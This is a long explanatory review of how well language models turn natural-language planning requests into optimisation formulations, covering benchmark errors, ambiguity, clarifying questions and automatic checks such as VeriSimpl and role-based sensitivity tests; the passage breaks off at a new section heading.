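GPT-5 scores between 67 and 83 per cent on the IndustryOR benchmark, depending on which group cleaned it. That 16-point spread is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and o4-mini on any of the four versions, and o4-mini scores slightly higher on one of them. Some versions may still contain errors, and the groups may have kept different problems. They may also have disagreed about what some problems mean, in which case ambiguity accounts for some of the models' remaining errors.

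### Which parts go wrong

Constraints seem to cause the most trouble. *OPT-Engine* varied the wording, objective and constraints of its problems separately, and identified the constraints as the main bottleneck. Refai and Ahmed compared formulations by GPT-5, LLaMA 3.1 and DeepSeek Math with correct ones, part by part, on four problems. The quality of the solution depended mostly on whether the model had included all the constraints and got their numbers right, and less on whether it had added superfluous ones. Four problems is a small sample for a general rule, but the finding makes sense, since an optimiser exploits a missing limit, as it did with the inspection benches.

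Many of the mistakes recur. *OptiMind* reports that models reversed the signs for goods entering and leaving a store, or assumed whole numbers where the text allowed fractions. Models also left out the link between using a facility and deciding to open it, so a plan could ship goods from a warehouse that the company never pays for. *OptiMind* turned such patterns into short written hints for each type of problem. With the hints, o4-mini's first-attempt score on Mamo-Complex rose from 76 to 88 per cent, so a good part of the error there came from gaps in specialist knowledge that short hints could fill.

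On the consulting tasks, the models made different kinds of errors. Wang and colleagues attribute 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's errors to fixed constraints. For Grok 4.6, 69 per cent of errors, and for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 71 per cent, concerned either the objective and the client's preferences or the handling of uncertainty and of what the planner knows at each stage. Hedging over several possible objectives might reduce the damage from some of Grok's mistakes.

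A manager's request rarely contains all the numbers, which are usually in a spreadsheet or a database. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took problems from NLP4LP and Mamo and moved the numbers into separate tables. In some versions they added irrelevant columns, or replaced a figure with data from which the model had to calculate or forecast it. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, with one attempt per task.

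Scores generally fell when the numbers were in tables instead of the text, because models had trouble matching the names in their formulation to the table entries. The highest average score was 0.77. The scoring gives part marks, such as 0.8 for a total 20 per cent away from the correct one, so no model can have got more than 77 per cent of the problems completely right. The problems were mostly school and undergraduate exercises. The models had to write in AMPL, a specialist modelling language, which may have lowered their scores.

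### Rewording a problem

A model that understands a request should produce the same formulation however the request is phrased. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) tested this in *When Words Change the Model*, using sudoku and ten problems from CSPLib, a public library of constraint problems. They first changed each problem's story but kept its structure, then also added a misleading remark. GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each had one attempt at every version.

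Claude 4 recognised the right problem in all eleven original descriptions. The best result was eight out of eleven with a new story and five with the misleading remark. A formulation counted as correct if it clearly aimed at the intended problem, even if some constraints were wrong.

One of the original problems is about scheduling cars with different optional equipment. When the cars were changed to knapsacks with different accessories, all three models replaced the separate demand for each type with a single total, a mistake none had made with cars. Memorization is a likely explanation, because the models, given the first half of each of the ten library descriptions, could closely reproduce the second half of four to six of them. High scores on famous problems may therefore overstate how well a model would handle a company's own unpublished problem.

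The fall from eight to five is harder to interpret, because some of the rewritten problems were arguably ambiguous and the experiment counts a reasonable reading of them as an error. For example, one misleading remark was that the company wanted to "maximise the amount of items" in each knapsack. All three models turned the task into a maximisation, as a human consultant might have done.

Newer models may also be less sensitive to wording. In *OPT-Engine*'s tests, rephrasing was a smaller obstacle than the constraints. The instructions around a request can still affect results, but inconsistently. In *OptiAgent*, adding a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) raised GPT-5.2's score on ComplexOR by 9 points. The prompt raised GPT-5.4's score on NLP4LP by about 1 point but lowered its scores on IndustryOR and LogiOR.

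### Whether better models will make hedging pointless

If translation keeps improving, the remaining chance of error may become too small to justify hedging. The fairest test compares successive models on the same cleaned problems. Between o4-mini and GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months later in 2025, the first-attempt error rate on the versions from *OptiMind* fell from 28 to 17 per cent on IndustryOR, from 24 to 12 per cent on Mamo-Complex and from 30 to 18 per cent on OptMATH. These are large gains, although GPT-5 is also the bigger model.

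GPT-5's lead over o4-mini shrinks when both models can revise their work. After five rounds, o4-mini's error rates were 21, 12 and 17 per cent, against 17, 11 and 10 per cent for GPT-5. So on IndustryOR and Mamo-Complex, most of GPT-5's lead came from reaching the right answer in fewer rounds. The 92 logistics problems that the LogiOR project published separately were harder, and GPT-5 still got 34 per cent wrong after five rounds.

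Smaller models have not improved steadily either. Luo and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-27B by only about one point on a single attempt. Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the older Qwen3-8B, scoring 46 per cent against 58, though both scored 65 per cent once they could revise. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current models would probably score higher, but these comparisons give little reason to expect the error rate to reach zero.

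There is more reason to expect correct formulations when a company solves the same kind of problem repeatedly. *OR for AI That Does OR* (2026) reports 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on five benchmark problems with two small open-weight models. The system compares candidate formulations in a simulator that has first passed a test on labelled examples of decisions. A company that can supply such examples may have little translation error left to hedge against, but someone with a new, one-off problem has none to supply.

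Even setting aside ambiguous requests, a user could not decide from a high average score whether to hedge on a particular request. If a model gets 95 per cent of a benchmark's 80 textbook problems right and 45 per cent of its 20 industrial ones, its overall score is 85 per cent. In the earlier example with plans a, b and h, hedging was the better choice when the probability of the favoured interpretation was below about 0.92. With those payoffs, a user with a textbook problem should commit and a user with an industrial problem should hedge. If they relied on the overall score, the first would hedge unnecessarily and the second would be far too confident.

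An average also gives every wrong total the same weight, whatever the regret, and does not show whether a model fails on the same requests every time. The run-to-run spreads that Wang and colleagues report do show this. Of the 31 tasks, Claude Opus 5 had mixed results on only three and failed five or six in all five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on ten and failed at most one every time. Running GPT-5.6 Sol again after a failure would often produce a different, feasible plan, and the difference could alert the user. On the tasks that Claude Opus 5 failed every time, more runs would probably have produced more failures, and if those shared the same mistake, the user could easily have taken their agreement as a sign that the plan was correct.

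## Ambiguous requests and what asking the user recovers

A translator that never made a mistake would still give some users the wrong formulation. Suppose two managers at the gearbox plant both write "we have an order for four housings". One needs the order to leave today, while the other can wait. The translator receives the same text twice, so whatever it writes will be wrong for one of them. If pᵢ is the share of people who mean interpretation i when they write a given text, then

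highest possible accuracy on that text = maxᵢ pᵢ.

If 80 per cent of managers use a sentence to mean A and 20 per cent use it to mean B, no model can interpret it correctly more than 80 per cent of the time from the sentence alone. A translator reaches this limit by always choosing A, the most common meaning. Past orders or company files can raise the limit, but only by adding information that the sentence lacks.

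Benchmarks contain such cases too. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies translating robot instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. In its data, 114 instructions appeared with conflicting reference formulas. Some of these conflicts may be labelling mistakes, but a system that gives one formula per instruction will lose marks on them either way.

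### What the text can and cannot correct

The same limit applies to individual errors in a request. She and colleagues count an error as recoverable only if every specification consistent with the description implies the same correction.

To test how well language models cope, She and colleagues took 138 complete problems from NL4Opt, NLP4LP and Mamo-Complex. They had a language model rewrite each one three times in the voice of someone with imperfect knowledge, such as a forgetful colleague, a planner who overstates targets or a manager unsure which policies are binding. Most descriptions contained about three errors, such as a wrong number, a reversed limit, a missing constraint or a preference stated as a rule. The 414 descriptions had 1,128 distinct errors, of which GPT-5.6 Sol judged 533 recoverable. Only 91 of the 414 descriptions held enough information to correct every error.

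That 78 per cent is not an estimate of how often real requests fall short, because the researchers planted the errors. Their instructions also allowed the evidence needed to correct the harder errors to be left out.

The researchers then built a system that tries to correct a description before translating it, a step they call alignment. The table gives the percentage of descriptions for which the solver's total was within 1 per cent of the reference answer. For DeepSeek, "before" means an ordinary prompt, and for the two Qwen models it means the same system before the researchers trained the model to make corrections.

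| Model | Before, all descriptions | After, all descriptions | After, enough information | After, too little information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.2 | 45.1 | 75.5 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no result | 39.4 | 72.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.9 | 47.9 | 81.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5 | 60.4 | 85.3 | 53.4 |

Alignment helped most when the description contained enough information to determine the answer. DeepSeek's accuracy on these descriptions rose from 48.4 per cent with a step-by-step reasoning prompt to 75.5 per cent with alignment, but only from 31.9 to 36.5 per cent on the rest.

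Qwen3-32B still got more than half of the second group right. The text lacked the facts it needed, so it must have guessed well or made mistakes that left the total unchanged. It was trained on other problems from the same benchmarks with similar errors planted in them, which probably gave it an unusually good idea of what the original would contain. A company's own request gives a model much less information for guessing what is missing.

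The same system can also ask the user questions. GPT-5.5 first decides whether the description is sufficient. It sent 286 of the 323 insufficient descriptions for questioning, along with 34 of the 91 sufficient ones, which didn't need it. A second GPT-5.5 agent then questioned a simulated user and rewrote the description. With Qwen3-8B making the initial corrections, accuracy rose from 47.1 to 73.2 per cent. The researchers combined separate runs to get the second figure and assumed that the needless questions did not change the results. On NL4Opt, accuracy reached 89 per cent, about the same as on the error-free originals, so the answers recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the planted errors there.

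She and colleagues also varied how the simulated user behaved, using all 323 insufficient descriptions each time.

| Simulated user's first reply | Descriptions fully repaired, out of 323 |
|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 296 |
| Incomplete | 295 |
| From memory, without a source | 296 |
| From an outdated or mismatched record | 291 |
| Two conflicting claims | 287 |
| Information unavailable | 0 (the system referred all 323 to a person) |

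The first five results are close because the user always supplies the correct record eventually. The experiment therefore tests whether the system notices a doubtful answer and asks again. It does not include users who are sincerely mistaken and stay mistaken.

Most failed repairs went wrong in the rewriting. Of 150 failures, 97 introduced a new error and 75 lost something that had been correct, with some doing both. In a smaller test, the researchers removed the instructions to preserve the rest of the description. The agent still recovered 99 per cent of the missing facts, but only 84 per cent of the descriptions were correct, compared with an average of 93 per cent with the instructions. A system can resolve an ambiguity by asking the user and still make a translation error, so it still needs to check its formulation.

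### Choosing what to ask

Sadeghi and colleagues built their system, SAILOR, for requests with missing numbers. A language model writes the formulation and guesses whatever it needs. The program treats any number in the code that does not appear in the request as a guess, and assumes that the true value lies between a hundredth of it and a hundred times it. By solving the problem again with different values from that range, it estimates how much each number matters. It then ranks every possible question q by

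score(q) = ΔH(q) × (0.5 + 0.5s).

Here ΔH(q) is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the number, and s measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the number affects the solver's result. After each answer, the program inserts the new value, solves the problem again and updates the ranking.

The SAILOR evaluation used 1,723 problems from seven benchmarks, with influential numbers replaced by phrases such as "some quantity". When SAILOR asked no questions, between 5.6 and 34.2 per cent of the totals matched the reference answer, depending on the benchmark. When it asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem, between 27.0 and 87.6 per cent matched. The simulated user always revealed the exact value, even when asked only whether it was above or below some figure.

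Ranking questions by their effect on the solver's result barely improved average accuracy, which was 66.4 per cent with ranking and 66.1 per cent without. Sadeghi and colleagues have switched it off in the released version. Ranking had little chance to help in this test because SAILOR could ask up to 30 questions and usually needed fewer than six, so it could ask about nearly everything in any order. It might matter more for a user who will answer only two questions.

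The choice of translator mattered far more. Replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini cut accuracy from 87.6 to 44.4 per cent on one set of linear problems, and from 64.3 to 9.5 per cent on IndustryOR. Correct numbers cannot fix a formulation with the wrong structure. On the hardest linear problems, SAILOR reached only 27.0 per cent accuracy, but accuracy was only 46.0 per cent even when the request contained every number.

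Ge and colleagues studied missing rules instead. Across 100 problems, they left the numbers visible and hid 178 facts about the objective, constraints and assumptions. Their system, InterOPT, keeps a list of gaps that could change the formulation. At each turn, a language model adds up to three gaps to the list and drafts three questions, each tied to an open gap if any remain. It then picks one, prioritizing questions that could change the objective, then those about constraints. The model decides when to stop, even if gaps remain open.

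A run counted as a success if the system recovered every important hidden fact. With multiple-choice questions, InterOPT succeeded in 67.5 per cent of runs and asked about ten questions. A simpler agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent and asked 2.4 questions. Vayanos and colleagues put the limit for preference surveys at about ten questions, so InterOPT asks nearly as many as an ordinary user will tolerate.

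With free-form questions, InterOPT's success rate was 53.8 per cent, below the 58.3 per cent for an interview method adapted from ORPilot, another system. InterOPT stopped too early in 40.6 per cent of those runs. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, also reached 58.3 per cent without a special method. These scores count recovered facts and do not directly measure how much the final plans improved.

The multiple-choice version offered three suggested answers and a fourth option for typing a correction. The researchers audited 1,129 choices from the simpler agent's runs and found that none of the three suggestions fitted in 132 of them, or about 12 per cent. When the form lacked the fourth option and the user had to pick the closest answer, success fell from 50.6 to 44.7 per cent. The two versions also asked different questions, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a question that offers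 only the system's own interpretations can leave out the one the user meant.

### Preferences that emerge from a plan

Both of these experiments assume that the user knows the answer and only needs to be asked the right question. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studied people who work out what they want by looking at plans. The task was to assign one of three start times to each of ten schools in San Francisco, which allows 59,049 schedules. GPT-4.1 played both the assistant and 436 simulated stakeholders, including parents, principals and transport coordinators. Each stakeholder had a hidden scoring function that rewarded schedules that gave one school a convenient time, limited how many students start at once and limited changes to the current timetable.

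After a single exchange, the assistant found a schedule with the highest possible score in 16.7 per cent of cases. Telling the stakeholder to share everything at the start raised this to 26.3 per cent, and a full conversation raised it to 65.1 per cent. A stakeholder might ask for a later start and object to crowding only after seeing a schedule that put too many students in the same slot. Stakeholders who spoke precisely succeeded in 73.4 per cent of conversations, against 56.9 per cent for those who spoke vaguely. An assistant that knew nothing about the district beforehand and wrote its own code succeeded in only 31.4 per cent of conversations.

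These figures probably overstate the benefit of conversation. Each simulated stakeholder had a tool that reported whether a proposed schedule was the best possible, so it could keep rejecting proposals until it got the best one. A real person has no such tool and might accept a mediocre schedule or reject a good one. The longer conversations also gave the assistant more attempts. Still, sharing everything at the start produced only a modest gain, which suggests that careful questions before the first plan may not be enough, and that users should see a plan before the system treats their answers as final.

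### Asking only when the model is unsure

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can decide which cases are uncertain enough to need a question. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, use it to translate robot instructions into temporal logic. The system builds each formula one symbol at a time and treats each symbol as a question with several possible answers. In outline, it works as follows:

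1. Calibrate on instructions with known correct formulas. For each symbol, ask the model ten times and record the share of valid replies that are correct. An instruction's error score is 1 minus the lowest such share in its formula.
2. Choose a target success rate, 1 − α. With D calibration instructions, sort the error scores from lowest to highest and let q be the score in position ⌈(D + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 200 instructions and a 95 per cent target, this is position 191.
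3. For each symbol in a new formula, keep every answer whose share of the replies is at least 1 − q.
4. If one answer remains, use it. If several remain, ask the user to choose. If none remains, stop.

Suppose q is 0.7, so the threshold is 0.3, and a similar system has to translate the plant's order. If the order leaves today in seven of ten replies and can wait in the other three, both readings meet the threshold and the system asks the user. If the split is nine to one, only the majority reading meets it, and the system goes ahead with that reading.

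The full method consults a second language model before asking the user for help, and keeps only the answers that neither model rules out. With a target of 99 per cent, it translated 99.2 per cent of test instructions correctly. It needed the user's help with 4 per cent of them, compared with 36.5 per cent without the second model.

The guarantee is that a new instruction will receive a correct formula with probability at least 1 − α, provided that future instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration examples and the user picks the right answer whenever the list contains it. This probability is an average over all instructions, so errors can be concentrated in the hard ones. Of the 1,000 instructions in the data, 195 were hard, and a 95 per cent target would still be met if about a quarter of those were wrong and all the others were right.

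For an ambiguous instruction, "correct" means the reading chosen by whoever labelled the calibration data. Sundarsingh and colleagues give the example of a robot that must avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass. The delivery could be a separate task, or start only after the robot reaches the street. They chose the first reading, and acknowledge that the system may do worse for users who read such instructions differently. If the model returns the labeller's usual reading ten times out of ten, the system will not ask the user to clarify, even if the user means the other one.

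Consistent replies can also be wrong for everyone. In one test of GPT-5.2, Wang and colleagues found that 37.5 per cent of the formulas that came out the same on every attempt were incorrect. Their method combines this consistency with a second test, which translates the formula back into ordinary language and compares it with the instruction. It then accepts or withholds the formula, using a threshold that limits the share of all instructions that result in an accepted but wrong formula.

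That limit allows a larger share of accepted formulas to be wrong than its value suggests. With a limit of 10 per cent, the method accepted 34.7 per cent of the instructions in one set of tests, so up to 29 per cent of the accepted formulas could have been wrong. The limit also applies only on average over many possible calibration sets, and it depends on future instructions resembling the calibration data. In another test with the same limit, the researchers set the threshold on their hardest instructions. Accepted errors came to 13.7 per cent on similar instructions and 15.1 per cent on easier ones, and a filter for unusual instructions lowered neither figure. A factory that starts a new product line would face the same problem, because its old labelled requests may not resemble the new ones.

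### When asking is better than hedging or review

The best argument for asking the user is that it brings in new information. Hedging only limits the damage from an ambiguity, and a reviewer who sees only the request cannot resolve it. In the earlier example with plans a, b and h, a perfect answer was worth 18 points more than hedging. The simulated users in She and colleagues' study needed fewer than two replies on average, which seems like little effort for a plan that someone will use every day.

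Real answers may be less reliable. Suppose the user picks the right interpretation nine times out of ten. If the system treats the answer as final, its average score is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80,

which is slightly worse than the 82 points from hedging without asking. A better system would treat the answer as evidence. If the user picks A, the probability of A rises from 0.8 to about 0.97, and the system should commit to plan a. If the user picks B, the probability of A falls only to about 0.31, so h is still the best plan. The average score is then 89.4, which is better than either asking or hedging alone.

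Some users do not know the answer. In an example from Drossman and colleagues, the assistant asks a school principal whether any schools share bus routes, and the principal does not know. Someone in the transport office might, but reaching them takes time. When the information was unavailable in the experiment by She and colleagues, the system produced no plan. That is sensible if the decision can wait, but if the plant has to start its shift in ten minutes, a hedged plan is more useful than an unanswered question.

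Asking also shares a weakness with hedging. If a system never considers that an order might be urgent, it will neither plan for that possibility nor ask about it. A reviewer who knows the plant might still spot the omission.

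## Automatic checks on a single formulation

A user who has answered every question still needs to know whether the formulation matches the request. A factory planning next week's production has no reference answer to compare against, so an automatic check must look for signs of a fault using only the request, the formulation and the solver.

### Small cases for a language model to judge

It is hard to read a page of constraints and say whether they are all correct. It is much easier to say whether a plan for nine items fits on benches with time for eight. VeriSimpl, the system built by Abdul Rahman and colleagues, uses the solver to break the hard question into many easy ones:

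1. A language model writes up to ten programs for the same request. If a program crashes, the model sees the error message and tries again.
2. For each constraint in a program, the solver looks for three plans: one inside the limit, one exactly at the limit and one just beyond it. All three obey the program's other constraints.
3. The language model judges from the request whether each plan is allowed. If the program is right, the model should accept the first two plans and reject the third.
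4. The solver finds the program's best plan. The system hides one value at a time, which may be the total, and asks the model to work it out from the request and the remaining values. It then hides every value at once, so the model has to solve the whole problem without a solver.
5. The system adds up the scores for the constraint questions, the single hidden values and the full problem. It returns the plan from the highest-scoring program, using a check on whole-number variables to break ties.

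Suppose a program for the gearbox plant allows nine hours at the inspection benches instead of eight. A plan that uses all nine hours might be one housing and eight brackets. The program accepts this plan but the request rules it out, so the mismatch lowers the program's score. In the timber-trading problem, a plan with an inventory of 21 breaks the faulty program's cap of 20, although the request allows it. To expose the same program's repeated storage charges, the system hides the profit and has the model recalculate it from the purchases, sales and stock.

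Abdul Rahman and colleagues tested VeriSimpl on 444 problems from NL4Opt, NLP4LP, ComplexOR and IndustryOR. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first averaged across the four sets and then across all 444 problems.

| | GPT-4o, average of sets | GPT-4o, all problems | R1, average of sets | R1, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 56.6 | 63.5 | 62.5 | 69.1 |
| With code errors fixed | 59.1 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 74.1 |
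| VeriSimpl | 65.5 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 79.5 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025, so the gains matter more than the absolute scores. VeriSimpl gained an average of 8.9 points with GPT-4o and 10.3 with R1 across the four sets. About half of the R1 gain came from fixing code that crashed. Sampling and judging added 6.4 points for GPT-4o and 4.9 for R1, the stronger model, but two models are too few to show whether the benefit shrinks as models improve. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a simple majority vote over the ten programs, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

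### When a program passes every question

The scores also indicate how much confidence to place in an answer. A program passes in full if the language model agrees with the solver on every question. With GPT-4o, 91.5 per cent of the programs that passed in full gave correct answers, which made up 34.2 per cent of all correct answers. With R1, the figures were 78.5 and 23.0 per cent.

Those are averages of the four sets, and some of the sets are tiny. On ComplexOR, only three of R1's answers passed in full, and two of them were correct. The published percentages imply that if every problem counts equally, about 92 per cent of full passes were correct with GPT-4o and about 91 per cent with R1. For GPT-4o they imply these counts:

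| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every question | 102 | 9 |
| Failed at least one | 224 | 109 |

The full check therefore had a detection rate of 92 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 69 per cent. A pass is good evidence that an answer is correct, but a failure is weak evidence of an error, since two thirds of the answers that failed were correct. Passes were also rare where users most need help. On IndustryOR, only 12 of GPT-4o's 96 answers passed the full check, and two of those were wrong.

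False alarms seem to come mainly from requiring the model to solve the whole problem unaided. When Abdul Rahman and colleagues used only the constraint questions with GPT-4o, 79 per cent of correct answers passed, but only 76 per cent of the answers that passed were correct.

### Changing a number and solving again

Li and Hai base the verdict on the mathematics of optimisation instead of a language model's opinion. Each number in a request has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement, a cost or a reward. The role limits how the solver's total can change when the number changes. For example, extra capacity can never make the best plan worse, because every earlier plan is still possible.

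Suppose a language model reverses the inequality sign in the gearbox problem and writes x + y ≥ 8 for the inspection limit. The test raises the inspection hours, say from 8 to 17, and solves the problem again.

| Formulation | Profit with 8 hours | Profit with 17 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: x + y ≤ hours | 780 | 900 | Pass |
| Reversed: x + y ≥ hours | 900 | No feasible plan | Fail |

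The machine cell can handle at most ten items, so no plan satisfies the reversed constraint at 17 hours. More time at the benches cannot make production impossible, so the formulation must be wrong. The test detects this error without using the correct profit.

A similar test makes an item so expensive that no sensible plan would include it, then compares the total with the total when the item is forbidden. Another sets every requirement to zero and checks that the cost is zero. A full audit takes about 25 solver calls and 0.014 seconds.

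Li and Hai compared their tests with a threshold rule from an earlier system called ReLoop. The rule cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and raises an alarm if the total changes by less than 5 per cent, assuming that a limit with no effect is probably missing from the formulation. This can reject a faithful formulation, because a limit can be present and still have no effect. In Li and Hai's example of a bakery with three depots, the cheapest plan leaves one depot closed, so cutting that depot's capacity doesn't change the total and the rule raises an alarm.

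For the main experiment, Li and Hai took 326 faithful formulations from NL4Opt and planted one error at a time. The table gives the percentage that each method flagged. The combined figures of 29 and 74 per cent are calculated from the rows above them.

| Change to the formulation | Li and Hai's tests, with a reference structure | Li and Hai's tests, without one | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
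| Reversed constraint | 73.3 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| Deleted constraint | 42.9 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4 | 16.5 | 62.9 |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2 | 19.9 | 89.8 |
| Maximising and minimising confused | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.4 |
| All five core errors | 56.1 | 29 | 74 |
| None (faithful formulation) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |

The tests raised no false alarms, and Li and Hai prove that they never will if the stated roles are right and the solver's arithmetic is exact. The threshold rule caught more errors but rejected more than half of the faithful formulations.

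The 56.1 per cent detection rate depends on a reference structure, a description of the correct constraints and objective taken from the benchmark's human annotations. A company with a new request has no such description, and without one the tests miss every deleted constraint. If the formulation has no inspection limit, changing the eight hours has no effect, but changing a real limit also has no effect when something else restricts the plan. At a detection rate of 29 per cent, checking and then committing would score about 72 in the earlier example with plans a, b and h, well below the 82 for hedging.

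The tests find some faults that benchmark scoring cannot. Of the planted errors, 1,321 left the solver's total unchanged, so comparing totals would have missed them. With the reference structure, the tests caught 40.4 per cent of these errors.

### False alarms from misread roles

In real use, a language model also has to extract each number's role from the request, and its mistakes bring back false alarms. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, extract the roles and write formulations for NL4Opt. The tests flagged 155 of the 562 formulations whose totals were correct. A language model reviewed the 155, with humans checking the doubtful cases and a sample of the rest. The review judged 36 faulty and 119 faithful. In many of the false alarms, Qwen had labelled a rate, such as hours per item, as a capacity or a requirement.

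Li and Hai then added a rule that skips a test when the extracted role contradicts the way the formulation uses the number. This cut the flags on correct totals from 155 to 13, but it also lowered the share of wrong totals that the tests caught from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent.

False alarms are especially harmful when a system uses a check to choose between candidates. On MAMO EasyLP, a set of simple linear problems, a majority vote over eight candidates gave the right answer for 43.6 per cent of problems. Filtering the candidates with the threshold rule before the vote reduced this to 29.8 per cent, because the rule rejected correct ones. Choosing with Li and Hai's own tests gave results statistically indistinguishable from the majority vote on all four benchmarks. Their tests are more useful for finding faults in a chosen formulation than for choosing one.

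### What the checks miss

Li and Hai prove that tests of this kind cannot detect some changes, such as a harmless rescaling of the whole objective, as in a change of currency.

The tests also miss a constraint that never binds during testing. Suppose the gearbox formulation contains an invented limit of 50 brackets a shift. If the best plan stays below 50 in every test, the results are the same with or without the limit. The limit does no harm until the plant expands and it starts to bind. In the experiments, the tests caught none of the rescaled objectives or redundant constraints, as the theory predicts.

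A wrong unit in a single number is more dangerous. When the timber program divided the storage capacity by 10,000, extra capacity still raised the profit, so a test that checks only the direction of change would miss the error. Swapping all the numbers for two similar items can expose some of these errors. At the gearbox plant, swapping the profit and machine time of housings and brackets should leave the best profit at 780 dollars. If the code multiplied the bracket profit by ten, the reported profit would be 7,200 dollars before the swap and 6,000 after it. The tests caught 38.8 per cent of planted tenfold errors, nearly all through such swaps. In the timber program, there is no second storage capacity to swap with the first, but VeriSimpl's concrete plans can make that error easy to see.

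VeriSimpl has a different weakness, because its language model may misread the request in a way that reproduces the error in the program it is judging. Abdul Rahman and colleagues describe a company that makes two dog foods. The program subtracted processing costs from revenue but left out the cost of grain and meat. When the system hid a production quantity, the model worked backwards from the inflated profit and arrived at the program's figure. When the system hid the profit, the model correctly subtracted the ingredient costs and the check failed. On another run, the model also left out the ingredient costs, and the program passed. Asking the same question several times might have caught this error, since the model sometimes got it right.

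Their second example concerns a bus company whose drivers work eight-hour shifts, each covering two consecutive four-hour periods. According to Abdul Rahman and colleagues, the program counted the drivers on duty in each period instead of those starting a shift, and the model used the same interpretation. This diagnosis is doubtful, because the program's total of 150 drivers is the true minimum. The second, fourth and sixth periods need 70, 50 and 30 drivers, and no driver can work in two of them. The program may have been correct, or it may have reached the right total by coincidence.

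Abdul Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that none of VeriSimpl's questions targets a part of the request that the program ignored. A question can still expose an omission by chance. For example, if the gearbox program has no inspection limit, a question about the machine cell might use a plan for ten brackets, which the model should reject because the benches cannot inspect them all.

### Language models as auditors

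Two other systems rely mostly on language models to judge a formulation. In *Opt-Verifier*, one model identifies the type of problem in the request and the constraints that such problems usually have. A second describes the finished formulation in the same terms, and a third compares the two descriptions. Separately, one model explains the solver's plan in ordinary language and another looks for absurdities in it.

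Having a model read the plan that a formulation produces can reveal a missing rule that the request never states. In one example, a formulation for moving water between reservoirs omits the rule that inflow to an intermediate reservoir must equal outflow. The resulting plan fills every canal to capacity, and a model reading it can detect that the flows do not balance.

Reading the plan caught 79 per cent of the faulty constraints that language models had produced themselves, and comparing the descriptions caught 67 per cent. In a separate test on altered formulations, between 83 and 93 per cent of rejections were reportedly justified. But nine in ten of the test formulations were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have had 90 per cent of its rejections justified.

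OptArgus, by Li and colleagues, divides the audit between four specialist agents, which examine the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code. Fixed rules then remove duplicate or weak findings. OptArgus raised false alarms on 14.7 per cent of 484 correct formulations, compared with 51.7 per cent for a single agent that used the same model. Its first finding named the exact type of error for 40.3 per cent of 1,266 planted errors. On 6,292 formulations written by language models, it scored 0.617 out of 1 on a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are justified, compared with 0.521 for the single agent.

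Specialists in operations research labelled all 6,292 formulations by hand to grade OptArgus. Among formulations with the right total, up to 31.1 per cent were structurally wrong, depending on the model that wrote them. *OptiMind*'s experts found no such cases among 30 answers from their own model, so the problem seems to vary a great deal between models.

Li and Hai also tested language models as judges, on 132 altered formulations and 60 faithful ones. Their own tests caught 47.7 per cent of the alterations with no false alarms. A single verdict from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 91.7 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 20.0 per cent, and a majority of five verdicts caught 93.2 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 11.7 per cent. In most of the false alarms, the model objected that a formulation allowed fractions, although the benchmark's annotations did not require whole numbers. Some of those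 objections may rest on reasonable readings of an unclear request.

The judge rejected formulations more readily when Qwen2.5-7B had written them. It caught 96.5 per cent of those with wrong totals but also rejected 35.6 per cent of those with correct totals.

### What a pass is worth

How far to trust a formulation that passes depends on the check and on how likely the formulation was to be right beforehand. Let p be the earlier probability that it is faithful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

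probability that it is faithful after a pass = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)].

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to starting probabilities of 80 and 50 per cent. All figures are percentages.

| Check passed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | After a pass, from 80 | After a pass, from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's tests, no reference structure | 29 | 0 | 85 | 58 |
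| Every VeriSimpl question, GPT-4o | 92.4 | 68.7 | 94 | 80 |
| Majority of five DeepSeek-V4-flash verdicts | 93.2 | 11.7 | 98 | 93 |

The rates come from different problems and kinds of error, so the table does not rank the checks. It does show that a check without false alarms can still provide little reassurance. Passing Li and Hai's tests raises the probability that a formulation is correct by only five to eight percentage points, because most faulty formulations pass too. An alarm is far stronger evidence, since it proves that the formulation contradicts a role taken from the request. Li and Hai estimate that reviewing every flag is worthwhile if using a wrong formulation costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a review.

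Li and Hai suggest combining the two kinds of check by acting first on alarms from the mathematical tests, then treating the language model's objections as advice. With the reference structure available, this combination caught 106 of the 108 planted errors that remained after they excluded the two kinds of change their tests cannot detect. The language model alone caught 105, so the main benefit of the tests was proving a fault in 63 cases.

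The probabilities in the table are averages over many errors. If the formulation and the judge share a misreading, the detection rate for that error could be close to zero, so a pass would add almost no information. Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the request has one correct reading. If the request is ambiguous, like the order for four housings, a pass shows at most that the formulation is a reasonable reading of the text. If the manager can wait, a judge that always treats such orders as urgent would reject the faithful formulation.

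## How well people review formal specifications, and at what cost

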